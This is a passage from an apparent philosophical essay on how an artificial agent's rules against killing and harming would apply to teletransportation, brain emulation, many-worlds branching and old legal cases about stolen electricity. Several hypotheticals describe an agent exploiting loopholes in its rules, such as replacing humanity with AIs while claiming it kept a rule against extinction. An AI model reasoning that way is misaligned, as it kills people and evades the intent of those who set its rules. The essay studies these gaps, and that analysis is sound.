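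The prohibition now covers every act open to the agent. The agent still has to act, and the obvious fallback is to pick the option that leads to the fewest deaths. But that turns the constraint into a goal, and the agent may run over one pedestrian today to prevent two deaths next month.

Halpern and Hitchcock discuss a simpler case, in which Jones dies at 79. He would not have died then if he had never been born, so the but-for test makes his birth a cause of his death. They reply that the question at an inquest is why he died rather than going on living, and someone who was never born does neither. This reply rules out his birth as a cause, but it does not rule out the van, because the passenger would otherwise have gone on living.

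They also propose to consider only alternatives at least as normal as what happened. This would excuse the van if the only alternative were to close the depot for good, but leaving at 9:01 is as normal as leaving at 9:00, so that alternative still counts. And if "normal" means "usual", the proposal excuses a factory that poisons a river every day, much as a predicted baseline excuses a man who beats his slave every day.

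A more promising repair is to count only deaths caused by certain routes, such as collisions and poisoning, and to ignore those that depend on a long series of other people's movements. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) develops measures of harm along separate causal pathways, and treats the choice of pathways and baseline as a normative decision that can't be derived from the data. The agent could then send out its vans again. But it could also send one at 9:00 because it wanted the passenger dead, which it couldn't have done with only the old model. The rule would therefore need a second clause that forbids choosing an act because of whom it will kill, whatever the route.

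## Disassembly and reconstruction of a person

To tell whether an act killed or harmed someone, an agent has to know which later person, if any, is that same person. This is rarely in doubt, because a person's body and memories normally stay together. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagined a machine that keeps the memories and replaces the body.

### The teletransporter

A traveller on Earth enters a cubicle and presses a green button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. The record goes to Mars by radio, which takes three minutes, and a machine there builds a brain and body exactly like his out of new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars remembers pressing the button and has the cut on his lip that the traveller got while shaving that morning.

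Some years later, the traveller tries a new scanner that makes the record without destroying him. He walks out of the cubicle on Earth and talks by video to the man on Mars, whom Parfit calls his Replica. But the new scanner has damaged the traveller's heart, and he will die within a few days. The Replica consoles him a little by promising to look after his wife and children and finish his book. Parfit calls this the *Branch-Line Case*.

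Everyone agrees that the Replica is exactly like the traveller, as one white billiard ball can be exactly like another. They disagree about whether he is the same person, as a white ball painted red is still the same ball. If he isn't, the first scanner killed every traveller it scanned.

### Who wakes up on Mars

Philosophers who think survival depends on the body say that the traveller dies on Earth. On the *physical criterion*, a person lasts as long as enough of her brain exists to be the brain of a living person. *Animalists* say that people are organisms and last as long as the organism does. The two views differ on brain transplants, since most animalists think the person would stay behind with an empty head, but both imply that the teletransporter kills the traveller. Olson argues in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism* that a material thing can replace its matter gradually, as living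 bodies do, but can't survive losing all of it at once. He thinks people are material things, so they can't be sent by telegraph any more than a stone or a dog can.

On *psychological-continuity* views, a later person is the traveller if his mental life derives from the traveller's in the right way. Parfit counts direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an intention or keeping a belief. A person today is *strongly connected* to someone yesterday if they have at least half as many direct connections as nearly every actual person has from one day to the next. *Continuity* is a chain of strong connections. The chain is necessary because most people have few direct connections to themselves twenty years ago.

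Psychological views differ over what must cause psychological continuity. The Replica is the traveller if any reliable cause is enough, but not if it has to be the normal cause, which includes the survival of the brain.

Other philosophers think survival involves a *further fact* beyond continuity of body or mind. The best-known version is that each person is a soul. If so, the traveller survives only if his soul goes to Mars, and no record of his cells could show whether it did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* also describes *anticriterialism*, the view that physical and psychological continuity are evidence of survival but don't always guarantee it.

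Parfit thinks that what people have reason to want in survival is psychological continuity rather than identity. He therefore considers being destroyed and replicated about as good as ordinary survival. On his view, a person's existence consists in a brain, a body and a series of related events, much as a nation's existence consists in its citizens living together on its territory. He compares questions about identity to asking whether a club that stopped meeting is the same club as one that some of its members start years later with the same name and rules. If the rules don't settle this, someone who knows everything the members did has nothing left to find out, and Parfit calls the question *empty*.

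W. V. O. Quine doubted that science fiction could settle what "same person" requires, because words have no more logical force than past needs have given them. Parfit replied that people react to these stories with strong beliefs about themselves, not just about words. But Quine's doubt is hard to dismiss when the words belong to a prohibition, because the people who first forbade killing had no reason to decide whether the rule covered a machine that rebuilds whoever it destroys.

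Philosophers still disagree about whether a person would survive a teletransporter that uses new matter. Of the 1,575 who answered this question in 2020, 35.2% accepted or leaned toward "survival", 40.1% toward "death", and 25.5% gave some other answer, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. On personal identity in general, 43.7% favoured a psychological view, 19.1% a biological view and 14.9% a further fact. Harm was not part of the teletransporter question, so someone who agreed with Parfit could have answered "death" and still been happy to use the machine.

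### The pattern view

Many people who hope to move their minds into computers believe a person is a pattern. The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2002) gives the usual argument in *Who am I?*. He points out that the particles in his body change within weeks, while their organisation persists, like the pattern water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. So perhaps, he says, he is "a pattern of matter and energy that persists in time". Olson quotes similar statements by Nick Bostrom, who expects that people could live as "information patterns" on computer networks, and by Daniel Dennett, who identifies a person with the organisation of information that structures her body's control system.

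If a person is a pattern, the traveller reaches Mars, because his pattern does. Kurzweil himself isn't so sure, and he leaves the question open. If someone copied him while he slept and told him in the morning that nobody needed his old body any more, he would object that he was still there and the copy was somebody else. But then copying him and destroying the original would be the end of him, and he sees no difference between that and gradually replacing his parts, which happens to everyone all the time.

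Olson argues that a person can't literally be a pattern. Many things can share one pattern, as all copies of *Moby-Dick* share a sequence of words, but a sequence of words can't fall asleep or change its mind. If a person is instead one particular instance of a pattern, the view no longer explains how she could get to Mars, because the machine makes another instance there. This is a good objection to the literal version of the view. But an article in Nautilus treats the view as a computational form of psychological continuity, and in that form it is no weaker than other psychological views.

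### Killed, harmed or neither

Suppose an agent with rules against killing and harming runs the original machine for Vera, who could expect forty more good years on Earth. A woman with Vera's memories then has forty equally good years on Mars.

| Account | Did the agent kill Vera? | Did it harm her? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical criterion or animalism | Yes | Yes, if losing her own future is what counts |
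| Psychological continuity, normal cause | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Psychological continuity, any reliable cause | No | No |
| Soul or other further fact | Nobody can tell | Nobody can tell |
| Pattern view | No | No |
| Parfit | Depends on the criterion, which he thinks matters little | No, or hardly |

The counterfactual definition of harm doesn't settle which of these answers is right. In the formula that Richens and colleagues proposed, harm is the amount by which a person would have been better off after a default action. If the default is leaving Vera alone and each good year is worth 1, her utility would have been 40. Her actual utility is also 40 if the woman on Mars is Vera, so the harm is 0, but if the woman is someone else, Vera's utility is 0 and the harm is 40. The agent could know the position of every molecule on both planets and still not know which number to use,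 because the formula requires Vera's utility but doesn't specify whether the years lived on Mars count as hers.

Adopting Parfit's view would mean changing the utility function to count the years of anyone psychologically continuous with Vera. An agent could also avoid the question by measuring average welfare across the population, which the machine leaves unchanged. But average welfare would stay the same even if the agent killed Vera and created an equally happy stranger.

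One can hold that the machine kills Vera without harming her. Gurba (2023), in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, attributes to Olson and David Shoemaker the view that identity over time is irrelevant to practical matters such as self-concern. An animalist who accepts this can say that Vera dies but loses nothing she had reason to care about. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) raises the same possibility for uploading, which might serve people's interests just as well even if it couldn't move them to a computer. Gurba argues, against Olson and Shoemaker, that any view of identity over time has ethical implications. If this animalist is right, a rule against killing forbids an agent to use the machine, but a rule against harming doesn't.

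### Copies, errors and delays

If the machine on Mars makes two copies of Vera, psychological views have a problem, because one woman can't be identical to two. The usual solution is to say that continuity preserves a person only if it doesn't branch. With one copy Vera survives, and with two she doesn't, so making the second copy kills her even though it does nothing to the first. Olson points out that Martians could then end his existence in mid-sentence by secretly scanning his brain and building a copy, and nobody would notice. David Lewis avoided this result by holding that if someone is going to divide, two people share her body beforehand, and both survive. (On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, people divide all the time.)

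The second copy makes less difference to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if their brain were about to be divided between two heads, most people would rather have both halves preserved than have one destroyed. This suggests they don't think division is as bad as death.

On the literal pattern view, the two copies are one person, just as two printed copies can be the same book. Destroying one would then kill nobody. An agent that accepted this could keep a spare copy of everyone and do what it liked to the other copies. Kurzweil notes that a copy would begin to have experiences of its own, so the patterns would soon differ. The agent would still need to know how different they must be before destroying one counts as killing.

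The Branch-Line Case raises a similar danger. Most people would say that the new scanner kills the traveller by damaging his heart, and animalists agree. But Parfit denies that the traveller's prospects are almost as bad as ordinary death, because the traveller has a Replica. An agent that followed Parfit could treat killing anyone with a recent copy as a minor harm.

An error rate of one in a million could mean that each journey changes a millionth of Vera's memories and traits. This would hardly matter on psychological views, since an ordinary night's sleep probably changes more. If the changes were random, it would take about 693,000 journeys to alter half of what she started with, and the chain of strong connections would still be unbroken. The pattern view is less clear. Kurzweil says that an inexact copy isn't a proper copy, but he also suggests that a copy is good enough if it could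 pass for him, which could make Vera's survival depend on how well her friends knew her.

If one journey in a million delivers nobody, every view on which passengers normally survive must treat each journey as carrying a small risk of killing the passenger. The expected harm to Vera is a millionth of forty years, or about 21 minutes. The animalists' assessment doesn't change, because they already hold that every journey kills the passenger.

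A delay makes little difference to whether Vera survives. In Parfit's story, the traveller has no brain during the three minutes that the message takes, and if any reliable cause of continuity is enough, a century in storage is no different in kind. Parfit gives the example of a gold watch that lies in pieces on a repairer's shelf for a month and is still the same watch afterwards. Vera's case differs because her parts don't last through the delay, as the watch's do.

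A century's delay does affect whether the agent harmed Vera. If she wakes up when everyone she knew is dead, her forty years may be worth much less to her than the ones she would have had, so the agent may have harmed her even on views on which she survives. The delay also gives somebody else time to kill her. If a clerk deletes the record after fifty years, then on the wide psychological view the clerk has destroyed her only chance of waking up, but on the animalist view she died fifty years earlier, so the deletion doesn't kill her.

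### Surgery that stops the brain

Surgeons already interrupt people's brain activity for short periods. In *deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, they cool a patient, usually to below 20°C, and stop the blood flow so they can operate on the heart or the aorta. *Perioperative electroencephalography in cardiac surgery with hypothermic circulatory arrest* (McDevitt, Gul and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 40 studies covering 3,287 patients. As a patient cools, the electrical activity of the cortex pauses for longer and longer until it stops, and the reverse happens as the patient warms up.

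The brain's electrical silence isn't always complete. According to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*, 75–88% of patients still have some electrical activity at 20°C, and in one study patients had to be cooled to 12.7°C before more than 95% had none. Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, got usable recordings from only nine of 36 patients. Three of the nine had slow brain waves during the arrest, and the other six had none. The researchers also played the words "apple, pear, banana" to patients through headphones. No patient remembered the words. Three picked the right fruits when asked to guess, though this may not mean much because those fruits are so common.

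These operations are good evidence against the view that a person can't survive a pause in the electrical activity of her cortex. The patients wake up with their memories, and nobody thinks the surgeon has killed them and replaced them with someone else (whether they are dead during the arrest depends on how one defines death). Their recovery also suggests that memories are stored in the structure of the brain and don't depend on constant activity, which is encouraging for people who want to record that structure.

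But the operations don't show that anyone could survive the teletransporter. The patient's brain stays in her skull, made of mostly the same matter, so animalists and psychological theorists agree that she survives. Vera's body, by contrast, is destroyed and replaced with an exact copy. The pause is also short. *Neurocognitive Monitoring and Care During Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Bypass* reports that surgeons generally consider 30–40 minutes at 18°C safe for children, and that the IQ scores of infants with one heart defect fell significantly if the arrest lasted longer than 42 minutes. In the studies that McDevitt's team reviewed, between 0% and 21% of patients had neurological problems afterwards.

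### What Vera can consent to

A heart patient and her surgeon agree about who will wake up, so she knows what she is consenting to, but Vera may not know what she would be consenting to. If the agent scans her without asking, her lack of consent doesn't affect who wakes up on Mars, but it does affect which wrong the agent commits. The agent has abducted her on views where she survives, and murdered her on views where she doesn't.

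Suppose she signs a form agreeing to "travel to Mars". If animalists are right, she agreed to travel but died instead. The agent could instead describe the procedure in terms that everyone accepts. The form would say that the scanner will destroy her brain and body, that a machine will build an exact replica, and that philosophers disagree about whether the replica will be her. If she signs that form, she accepts a risk of death, much as a patient does before dangerous surgery. Her consent may make the procedure permissible under a rule that lets people risk their lives. But a rule might forbid killing even people who agree to die, and her consent doesn't settle whether the agent killed her.

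A club can have a rule about how its members may revive it, and that rule then decides whether a later club is the same one. If questions about personal identity are empty in the way Parfit describes, people could perhaps settle the question by adopting a similar convention that a replica counts as the traveller. But if people are organisms or souls, a convention could not move Vera to Mars.

The agent can't find out by asking the passengers either. A replica would feel well and remember a successful journey whether or not the original had died, and an original who had died couldn't report it. The traveller in Parfit's story is nervous before his first trip and is reassured that his wife has often used the machine and is well, but a replica of her would be well too.

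### Who counts as "us"

The same disagreement affects rules meant to protect humanity as a whole. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, argues that what counts as an existential risk from superintelligent AI depends on what kind of thing people are. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to end Earth-originating intelligent life, or to destroy its potential permanently and drastically. Writers on existential risk usually treat it as a risk to "us" but rarely explain who that includes.

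If people are organisms, as animalists hold, a non-biological AI can't be one of us, and we are extinct if only such AIs remain. Sauchelli suspects that at least some writers on extinction wouldn't use the word if our descendants evolved into a new species with minds like ours, so animalists may want to count biological successors as part of humanity. They would still have to say that humanity had died out if people escaped a ruined environment by replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with machinery. Many people who worry about extinction would probably see that as survival.

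If people are minds, and minds don't need a biological brain, then some AIs could count as some of us, and a future with only those AIs might not count as our extinction. On the psychological view, an event that cut everyone off from their memories could also end us while leaving every body alive, which is a risk animalists wouldn't recognise. Sauchelli doesn't argue for either theory, but doubts that current kinds of AI system could be some of us, because it isn't clear that digital systems can have the right sort of consciousness.

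An agent with a rule against causing human extinction could come to accept a psychological theory of what makes something one of us, replace everyone with AIs that fit it, and conclude that it had kept the rule. It would still have killed billions of people, because an AI can be one of us without being any of the people who died. A separate rule against killing individuals would forbid this, unless the agent first scanned everyone into a computer and believed they had survived. In a PhilPapers survey question about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 54.2% of the 1,016 philosophers who answered accepted or leaned toward "death", and 27.5% toward "survival".

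## Harm across the branches of many-worlds physics

In 1957, Hugh Everett proposed the interpretation of quantum mechanics in which people constantly split into different branches. If he was right, almost any act that might kill someone does so in some branch.

### How a world branches

In quantum mechanics, a particle's state can combine several alternatives. An atom in a box can be in a *superposition* of being in the left half and being in the right half. Each alternative has a number called its *amplitude*. Under the Born rule, the squared size of the amplitude gives the probability that a measurement will find the atom in that half.

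When physicists fire atoms at a barrier with two slits, the two routes *interfere*: an atom's chance of hitting a given spot behind the barrier is higher at some spots, and lower at others, than the sum of its chances by each route. If each atom simply went through one slit or the other, its chance would equal that sum at every spot. Interference is therefore evidence against the idea that the atom is really in one half and nobody knows which.

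Cats don't visibly interfere, because a cat constantly disturbs the air and light around it in ways that record where it is. This process, *decoherence*, stops large-scale alternatives from affecting each other. Wallace (2026), in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, explains what follows if the same equations apply to everything. Suppose a device kills a cat if it finds an atom on the left and spares the cat if it finds the atom on the right. The cat ends up in a superposition of dead and alive. Somebody who looks at the cat enters a superposition too, in which one version of her sees a dead cat and the other sees a live one. Before long the whole planet has two *branches*, each of which looks like the ordinary Earth. A branch's squared amplitude is its *weight*.

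Rival theories avoid the extra branches in different ways. Collapse theories add a random process that leaves only one alternative, David Bohm's theory adds particles that always have definite positions, and QBists treat the quantum state as a record of what someone expects to observe. Wallace argues that none of these rivals reproduces more than a fraction of the predictions that physicists have confirmed, because most of those predictions need quantum field theory. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026), which favours Everett, concedes that physicists are far from consensus.

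### A death with a weight of one in a million

Suppose an agent runs a clinic under a rule never to cause a death. It X-rays Leo's chest, and in an alternative with amplitude 0.001, the radiation damages a cell and gives him a fatal cancer. The weight of that alternative is 0.001 squared, or one in a million. If there is only one world, the X-ray will almost certainly not kill Leo, but if Everett was right, there is certainly a branch in which it does.

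Taken literally, the rule then forbids the X-ray and every other option. If the agent sends Leo home, he dies on the way in some branch. Even resolving to do nothing doesn't guarantee compliance. Price (2008) points out in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* that every intention has some small chance of failing, so whatever someone decides to do, some of his successors don't do it.

The rule also can't distinguish an X-ray from a shooting unless it accounts for branch weight. If the agent shoots Leo, the gun jams in some low-weight branches and he lives. Both acts therefore leave Leo dead in some branches and alive in others.

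This matters even if the agent isn't convinced that the many-worlds interpretation is true. If it gives the interpretation a 10% probability and counts a death in any branch as a death, it must conclude that the X-ray has about a 10% chance of causing a death, a risk no clinic would accept.

Counting the victims instead of weighing them would require a definite number of branches, and Wallace argues that there isn't one. The number depends on how finely one describes the world. In Leo's case, a description that records only whether the X-ray kills him has two branches, and he dies in one of them. If the description also distinguishes 99 cells in which the fatal damage could start, he dies in 99 branches out of 100. The total weight of the fatal branches is one in a million in both descriptions.

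So there is no definite number of people an act will kill, but nearly every act will kill someone in some branch. Simon Saunders has defended a more sophisticated way of counting branches, whose ratios agree with the weights. If he is right, only one in a million branches is fatal by number as well as by weight, but Leo still dies in those branches.

### The Deutsch–Wallace theorem

In 1999 the physicist David Deutsch argued that a rational person who believes in the branches will treat their weights as probabilities. He defined probability in terms of preferences. Someone who is indifferent between getting $20 in the branches where a measurement comes out "up" and getting $10 in every branch is treating the "up" branches as having a probability of one half.

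Wallace turned the argument into a theorem in *A formal proof of the Born rule from decision-theoretic assumptions* (2009). *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), a critical commentary, sorts its axioms into four about which acts are available, two about rationality in general and four about rationality in a branching world. In words, the ones that matter most here are:

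- The agent can rank all her options, and her plans agree with what her successors will want.
- If two acts lead to the same physical state, she values them equally.
- She doesn't care about branching in itself. If a branch splits and everyone gets the same reward in each part, nothing has got better or worse.
- A small enough change to an act doesn't reverse her preferences.

Suppose "up" and "down" each have weight one half. One bet pays on "up" and the other pays on "down". After the payment, somebody erases all record of the result. Both bets now lead to the same physical state, in which a branch with the money and a branch without it have equal weight, so she must value the two bets equally. If the weights are instead one third and two thirds, she can imagine splitting the heavier branch into two equal ones, which gives three equal branches. She doesn't care about the split itself, so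 the heavier branch must count twice as much as the lighter one. By the same reasoning, the branch in which the X-ray kills Leo counts for one part in a million.

It is odd to speak of probability when every outcome happens and the agent knows it. In *Understanding Deutsch's probability in a deterministic multiverse*, Hilary Greaves drops the idea that the agent is uncertain. She reads the branch weights as a *caring measure*, which specifies how much a rational agent should care about what happens in each branch.

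The theorem is less useful for a prohibition than it might seem, because it ranks acts, while a constraint needs a boundary between permitted and forbidden acts, as the robot in the corridor did. The last axiom also rules out an absolute prohibition, because an agent that refuses every act with any weight on branches where someone dies would reverse its preference when that weight fell from one in a trillion to zero.

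The axiom about branching is also open to question. It implies that if a branch in which Leo is dying splits in two, the result is no worse, even though two men are now dying. Wallace can answer that nobody should care about a number that doesn't exist. That is a good answer to someone who wants to minimise the number of victims, but someone who objects to there being any victim at all isn't relying on that number.

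### Why weight should matter

David Albert asked why someone shouldn't care more about the branches in which she is fatter, since there is more of her there. Nobody recommends this, but it is hard to say what makes it irrational. Wallace answers that the rule violates one of his axioms. Someone who followed it would, for instance, value a branch less whenever her successor there lost weight. *Decision Theory is a Red Herring* replies that the real question is whether to accept the axioms.

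Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, also describes a rival way of weighting a person's successors. Everettians reply that such schemes require a definite number of successors, and that no such number exists. But *Analysis of Wallace's Proof of the Born Rule in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2018) denies that Wallace's theorem shows it would be rational to follow the Born rule, and repeats a worry that the argument is circular. Decoherence is only approximate, and calling the remaining interference negligible may already require assuming that things with very small weight don't matter. If so, the argument for giving low-weight branches little concern assumes part of its conclusion.

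Price's objection is the most relevant to a prohibition. He argues that people normally ignore unlikely victims because those victims probably don't exist. In a branching world they do exist, and the low weight of their branch doesn't make their pain less real. *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation* (2015) adds that the other branches could in principle interfere with ours, which makes them hard to dismiss as mere possibilities.

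Price illustrates this with a swimmer who loses his right leg to a shark at Bondi Beach. Surgeons offer to copy his left leg and attach the copy. The operation has small risks, which he happily accepts. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body, take a leg from the copy and leave a legless twin in another ward, holding the consent form that "he" signed. Price finds this much worse, and doesn't feel any better if the other ward is in a branch with very low weight.

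Price concludes that choices in a branching world resemble choices about how to share goods among a group. A parent may prefer to leave $1,000 to each of seven children rather than $1,100 to six and $1,000 to the seventh, even though the second will would leave no child worse off. Similarly, someone might refuse to let any of her successors in different branches fall below a certain baseline just so that others can gain a little. Greaves replies that sharing among one's own successors is different because they are all the same person as the one choosing. Price answers that decision theory is concerned with what the person choosing cares about now, whether or not the people affected are her.

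I think Price is right that rationality alone doesn't require anyone to care in proportion to weight. But his alternatives can't replace weight in a prohibition, because every act leaves somebody below any reasonable baseline in some branch. He also mentions a view that gives every outcome that occurs an equal claim to attention. This avoids counting branches, but it again treats the X-ray and the shooting as equivalent. To tell them apart, an agent has to use weight or something very like it, even if it can't prove that it should.

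### Thresholds for risk and for weight

Absolute prohibitions were hard to apply to small chances long before anyone applied them to branches. In *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006), Frank Jackson and Michael Smith imagine a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, who can be saved only by shooting him. Nobody knows whether he is doing it on purpose. Shooting him is permissible if he is, but if he isn't, he is innocent, and an absolute rule forbids killing the innocent.

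*Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (Huemer 2010) describes three ways to apply the rule under uncertainty. The rule could apply whenever there is any chance of breaking it, but then it would forbid almost everything. It could apply only when the agent is certain that an act would break it, which would forbid almost nothing. Or it could apply only above some threshold of probability, for example by allowing the shot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%.

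But suppose there are two skiers on two slopes, each threatening ten people and each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The agent may shoot either one. The chance that at least one is innocent is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so it seems the agent may not shoot both. Huemer finds it absurd that two acts could each be permissible whether or not the agent does the other, yet be forbidden together. He notes that criminal courts face the same problem, because a system that convicts on anything short of certainty will eventually punish innocent people.

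In *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply that constraints protect individual people, and a pair of skiers isn't an additional person with its own rights, so the agent may shoot both if the evidence against each is strong enough. This removes the contradiction, but it allows an agent to keep shooting people until it has almost certainly killed an innocent person. After a hundred shootings, the chance that all the victims were guilty is under 2%.

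The arithmetic is the same if branch weight replaces risk. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the clinic may X-ray any one patient, but once it has X-rayed 101, the branches in which it has killed somebody have a total weight just over the threshold. Aboodi and colleagues would consider each patient separately, and the branches in which any given patient is killed have a total weight of no more than one in a million.

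However, their reply now depends on who the individual is. If it is Leo as he was before the X-ray, his risk is one in a million. If it is the man with cancer in the thin branch, the X-ray is certain to kill him, and he could say that a rule meant to protect individuals hasn't protected him. Which of them has the claim depends partly on what happens to a person who divides.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the simpler remedy of ignoring any sufficiently small chance of wrongdoing. This is fairly easy to defend if there is only one world, because the ignored wrongdoing will probably never happen, but an Everettian who ignores a low-weight branch believes that the wrongdoing in it will happen.

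An older approach limits the rule to intended harm. According to the *doctrine of double effect*, a pilot may bomb a military target even if he foresees that some civilians will die, but he may not aim at the civilians. Huemer considers whether absolutists could use this doctrine to avoid the problem of risk, and objects that people can't be certain of their own intentions and that someone may intend to harm a person who is only probably guilty, as in the skier's case. Still, a rule against intended killing holds up better than most under Everett. The agent knows that the X-ray will kill Leo in some branch, but his death is not part of its plan, whereas it would be if the agent shot him. But the rule would also permit careless X-rays at a hundred times the dose, so a clinic would still need a limit on branch weight.

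### Certain harm to a few

Someone who accepts all this might still think that killing a few people for certain is worse than exposing one person to a small risk. On that view, the X-ray is more serious under Everett, even though the numbers are the same. *Set Theory and Many Worlds* (2023) mentions a treatment that will probably cure you but might leave you much worse off, and suggests that a view on which people divide probably raises moral conundrums.

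For a comparable case without the physics, suppose a health service vaccinates a million people and knows that exactly one has an undetectable allergy that will make the vaccine fatal. Each person faces a one-in-a-million chance of death, as Leo does if there is only one world, but someone is certain to die. Most people would probably allow the programme, because everyone had good reason beforehand to accept the vaccine. Leo also had good reason to accept the X-ray, and the man who dies in the thin branch was Leo when he accepted it.

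The branches make little difference on this view, but they matter a great deal to someone who would allow a single risky X-ray but forbid the vaccination programme. The reason for forbidding the programme is that the person who dies has a full-strength complaint, whatever his chances were beforehand. Under Everett, every risky X-ray has a victim in some branch, so anyone who reasons this way has to forbid both or find a reason to allow both.

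The cases differ in two ways. The health service can say how many people it will kill and how many it will save, whereas the clinic has only branch weights. And the people who gain from the vaccine are strangers to the person who dies, while those who gain from Leo's X-ray are other versions of him. That may make the trade easier to accept or, as at Bondi, harder.

### Whether everything practical stays the same

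Many Everettians think their view should not change ordinary decisions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the physicist Lev Vaidman recommends that people care about their future worlds in proportion to each world's weight, in which case they will behave much as they would if there were only one world. *Ethical implications of the quantum multiverse*, a post on LessWrong, likewise argues that the interpretation should affect how people feel about their lives but not what they decide.

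*Ethics in Many Worlds*, a forum post, argues for the opposite view with a toy model in which every world splits into ten each day. A five-hour spa visit today benefits one person, but a two-hour visit in ten days benefits ten billion copies, so waiting seems far better. The argument works only if branches can be counted. If branches are weighted instead and their total weight stays constant, the five-hour visit is still better. One commenter compares weighting experiences to multiplying by the number of people who have them. The post's author finds it strange that weight should affect how much an experience matters, since a person in a low-weight branch feels the same as anyone else would.

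Jonah Wilberg denies that the experiences of people in low-weight worlds are less valuable, but he still uses weights to decide what to do. That is probably the best position for someone who wants a prohibition to keep working, but it makes weighting a moral principle that people have to adopt. *The Costs of Rejecting Quantum Immortality* makes a related argument against Everettians such as Wallace who want to add nothing to the physics. Some people think that nobody need fear death, because everyone always survives in some branch. The paper argues that these Everettians can't reject this idea without either a stronger notion of personal identity or facts about value that aren't physical.

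The philosopher David Pearce has argued that people who accept the many-worlds interpretation should drive with extreme caution, so that they injure someone in fewer branches. Vinding, in *Why the Many-Worlds Interpretation May Not Have Significant Ethical Implications*, denies that this follows. If driving slowly is worthwhile when the branches containing an injury have a given total weight, it was already worthwhile when an injury had the same probability in a single world. Pearce's argument has force only for people who treated small risks as zero, as a driver under an absolute rule against causing injury may have done.

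A more radical worry is that nothing anyone does matters, since every outcome occurs anyway. Pruss (2021) argues that if reality as a whole is the same whatever we do, consequences become irrelevant to ethics, and duties about one's own conduct may be weakened too. In *Every History*, Knutzen raises a parallel problem for an infinite universe in which every possible history takes place somewhere. An Everettian can reply that her acts change reality because they change the branches' weights. Anyone who denies that weight matters morally can't use this reply.

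Even an agent that cares about weight may sometimes choose differently. Vaidman imagines someone who is forced to play Russian roulette but can choose between an ordinary revolver and one fired by a quantum measurement. He should choose the quantum gun if he most wants some version of himself to survive, but the ordinary one if he is terrified of dying, because it may not kill any version of him.

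An agent under a prohibition could face the same choice. Suppose it has to expose Leo to a one-in-six chance of death, and can use either a quantum device or a die that somebody rolled yesterday and covered with a cup. The two are equivalent under a rule that limits risk. Under a rule against causing a death in any branch, the die is better because it may already show a number that spares him. But the roll may itself have split the world. Andreas Albrecht and Daniel Phillips claimed in 2014 that even an ordinary coin toss does so, while Vaidman thinks the question of how often this happens outside a laboratory is complicated. If Albrecht and Phillips are right, and the same is true of dice, Leo dies in some branch whichever method the agent picks.

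## Stolen electricity, tapped telephones and trespass by computer

Judges have often had to apply an old prohibition to something its drafters never imagined. On a *literal reading*, the rule covers only what its words mean in ordinary or technical use, even if that leaves out acts that seem just as bad. On a *purposive reading*, judges interpret the words in light of what the rule's makers wanted to protect. A legislature can also write a new rule for the new case.

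### Whether current is a thing

The German criminal code of 1871 defines a thief as someone who takes another person's movable thing in order to appropriate it unlawfully. Gas counted as a thing because it takes up space, so lighting your rooms with a neighbour's gas was theft. By the 1890s, people could use a neighbour's electric current instead. Brodowski (2010), in *Strafbare Entziehung elektrischer Energie durch Aufladen eines Mobiltelefons*, describes how the courts and parliament responded. The Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, decided in 1896 and again in 1899 that current is not a thing, so taking it was not theft. The judges also couldn't punish it as if it were theft, because German criminal law bars punishment by analogy.

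The Reichstag first discussed a bill on 27 February 1900, and it was law by 9 April, according to *Elektrizität*, an entry in the index to the Reichstag's debates. The *Gesetz betr. die Bestrafung der Entziehung elektrischer Arbeit* (1900) punishes anyone who, intending to appropriate it unlawfully, draws another's "electrical work" from an installation through a conductor not meant for its proper withdrawal. The statute doesn't use the word "thing", so it applies whatever physicists think electricity is.

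But the clause about the conductor left gaps. Bypassing the meter is an offence under it, but using the owner's electric cooker without permission isn't, because the cooker's cable is there to draw current. In 1908 the Reichstag passed a resolution asking for a law that would protect electrical energy more effectively. Lawyers still disagree about sockets. Brodowski points out that, on one common view, the verdict can depend on whether the culprit plugged an appliance in or found it already plugged in. In 2009 an employer dismissed a man for charging his phone at work, which used about 0.00014 euros' worth of electricity, but later withdrew the dismissal.

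J. J. Thomson identified the electron in 1897, between the two judgments. Some modern commentators argue that the special offence is unnecessary because electrons are matter, so a thief could be taking a thing. Brodowski thinks this argument is absurd as physics. When current flows, the electrons shift back and forth over submicroscopic distances, and these movements largely cancel out. Most of the electrons are back in the owner's wires when the thief switches off, so he has used up energy but returned whatever "thing" he took.

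Here, relocating a concept in a better theory can miss the point of the rule. An agent that searched its new model for the physical object closest to "current" would probably settle on the electrons. Its ban on theft would then apply again, but to electrons, which the man with the bypassed meter hardly takes.

German law [still doesn't treat electricity as a thing](#), 

although it counts liquids and gases, as Heinrich (2024), in *Diebstahl, § 242 StGB*, sets out. East German judges read the same word the other way. Neue Justiz (1971), a law journal, reports the case of a man whose supplier cut off his power in March 1968 because he hadn't paid his bills. He broke the seal on the meter and bridged the line, and did it again after inspectors caught him. On appeal he argued that energy isn't a thing. The court answered that the code protected socialist property as a whole, so the material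 form of the property made no difference. (He won a new hearing anyway, because the lower court had calculated the damage wrongly.) The *Strafrecht DDR Lehrkommentar* (1969) gives an economic reason for having no special offence: taking a battery and tapping a line are essentially the same.

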